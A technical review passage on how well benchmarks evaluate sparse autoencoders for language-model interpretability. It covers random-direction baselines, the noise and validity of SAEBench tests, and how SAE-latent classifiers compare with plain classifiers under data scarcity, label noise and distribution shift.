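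The frozen decoder in the table was initialized with directions that followed the overall spread of real activations. When the directions were instead drawn uniformly at random, explained variance was 0.430, close to the 0.41 predicted by the formula for random directions. The prediction is 0.41 because the best 160 of 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions have squared similarities of about 0.0043 each, which makes *S* 0.69. The close agreement may be partly luck, since real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Still, a wide dictionary clearly gets a good deal of its reconstruction score from its size alone.

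The soft-frozen version leaves room for a lot of learning. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance that an arbitrary feature has a similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction. That rules out a close match, but a partial match may be enough for editing. The researchers also tried stricter limits, and at 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, the editing score fell to 0.681 and the explained variance to 0.691.

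The frozen decoder has a different weakness, in that its encoder is still fully trained. Probing and automated interpretability use only when and how strongly a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter test of those two scores, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

The editing results for the other layers are inconclusive. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the handicapped versions scored between 0.491 and 0.509. All of them may have failed at the task, so their similar scores do not show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

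Chanin's results are a partial defense of SAEs. He made two damaged copies of a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other had all random weights and a threshold that gave it about the original L0.

| SAE | Probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
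| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The fully random copy did much worse than the original on these three tests and on the three others he ran, so the benchmarks can detect an SAE that has learned nothing. But the shuffled copy scored as well as the original on probing and interpretability, even though each latent now added the wrong direction, so these two tests cannot support any claim about the directions in a dictionary.

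The random copy and the frozen encoder, which both use random encoder directions, also had similar probing accuracies of 0.73 or 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for a trained SAE. Guessing gives 0.5, so random directions achieved about two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The two studies' results are therefore more alike than their conclusions suggest. Training an SAE helps, but a score well above chance does not mean that the SAE has found features. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

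Top-k's success on toy data did not show up in these tests, since handicapped top-k SAEs again scored close to fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its advantage is an artifact of the simple setting. The tests are too weak to support that conclusion, because they have been shown to be insensitive to the directions. Top-k SAEs might have more accurate directions on a language model too, and these scores would not reveal it.

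In the study of SAEs for randomly initialized transformers, the language model is random and the SAE is trained normally. Even a random transformer's activations depend on its input tokens, so an SAE can learn latents that respond to particular words and are easy to describe. Good scores on such a model show that a latent can be interpretable without representing anything the model learned. Comparing against a random model therefore tests whether the scores reflect the model's learned computation, while comparing against a partly random SAE tests whether they reflect what the SAE learned.

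### What the benchmarks can distinguish

Chanin also asked whether SAEBench's scores are precise enough to compare designs. From his five runs on one SAE, he calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single scores on each test. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, the threshold is

$$|\Delta| = t \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

where *t* is 2.78, the usual 95% value for a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

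| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared partly random SAEs with trained ones, scoring interpretability once per SAE on 200 latents. When Chanin used 200 latents instead of 1,000, the standard deviation was 0.010, which gives a threshold of about 0.04. The difference between Korznikov and colleagues' scores, 0.87 and 0.90, is smaller than that. In one-latent probing, the gap of 0.03 was about as large as the variation between runs of the trained SAEs. So some of the apparent ties may only mean that the tests were too noisy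 to separate the SAEs.

Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, to check whether the tests measure the right thing, since a repeatable score may not. He built synthetic versions of three tests and compared how they ranked his 35 SAEs with how closely the SAEs matched the true feature directions. Probing for single features and for combinations of features agreed reasonably well with that match, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. However, when the probe could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, most SAEs scored above 0.99, which made good SAEs hard to tell apart.

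The other two tests did badly. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. The correlation for spurious correlation removal was 0.65 when 10 latents were removed but −0.64 when 500 were removed. Chanin also tested a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. At the standard setting, this SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

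Both tests also gave misleading results on four new SAEs he trained on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents removed, the SAEs' scores fell as training went on, which would imply that less training is better. He recommends against using either test.

This weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on both tests in SAEBench. Their advantages in probing, editing and absorption remain, though Chanin did not audit the absorption measure. The SynthSAEBench result also supports Matryoshka SAEs, because that benchmark compares latents directly with true features.

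Small differences between designs are even harder to judge. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in a single setting, with three runs of each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. The rankings from different tests were more similar when he compared SAEs with larger differences, such as BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Their average rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four variants. Showing that one design is slightly better than another at isolating concepts therefore requires several training runs.

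### SAE latents against plain classifiers

The most reliable test in the audit uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected to compare SAEs with ordinary classifiers. They reasoned that if SAE latents correspond to concepts, a classifier trained on latents instead of raw activations should be able to learn a concept from fewer or worse examples. The tasks range from detecting emotions in tweets to recognizing front-page headlines.

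For each task, the researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on the text and took the activation at the last token. They then picked the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors, decision trees and small neural networks.

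When many SAEs are compared on the test data, the best one will often beat a single baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose between methods by their validation scores, as a practitioner would have to.

SAEs had not helped when data was plentiful and balanced, but the researchers expected them to do better in harder conditions, so they tried four:

- With scarce data, they trained on as few as two examples.
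- With unbalanced classes, positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- With noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- With a shift in the text, they changed the language of the test examples, altered names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of the first three problems. They scored better in validation on up to 40 datasets, so they had a fair chance to help. After a shift in the text, the SAE classifier often did worse than plain logistic regression.

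To find the cause of that weakness in three tasks, they had one language model describe the eight most useful latents and another rank them by relevance. In a task about the phrase "living room", a latent for mentions of living rooms ranked first and one for scientific equipment ranked last. Using only the top-ranked latent improved performance on the changed text by 0.024 in this task and by 0.052 in another. Some latents had apparently picked up accidental patterns in the training examples. For the third task, recognizing politicians, they concluded that all eight latents were needed.

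Widening the SAE from about 16,000 latents to a million made little difference to the classifiers, while a higher L0 improved them. If the main problem for these concepts were features missing from a narrow dictionary, the extra width should have helped. The results fit better with too few latents being active. However, most of the 113 concepts are fairly common, and width may matter more for rare ones.

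Classifiers gave no advantage on these datasets even with 128 SAE latents, which counts against the explanation that one label needs several latents. The datasets use human concepts, which may differ from the model's features, but the same shortfall appears on SynthSAEBench for the true features themselves. Defenders of SAEs could argue that classification is the wrong test, because labeled data makes SAEs unnecessary. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues tested some uses of this kind, such as finding wrong labels and accidental patterns in datasets. The SAE latents revealed such problems, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results.

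They do not rule out benefits elsewhere, and they cite three positive cases. SAE latents have helped researchers remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model that scores responses, and stop a model from writing regular expressions when labeled examples were scarce. Each study examined a single example, and the researchers differed in how carefully they chose the methods to compare against.
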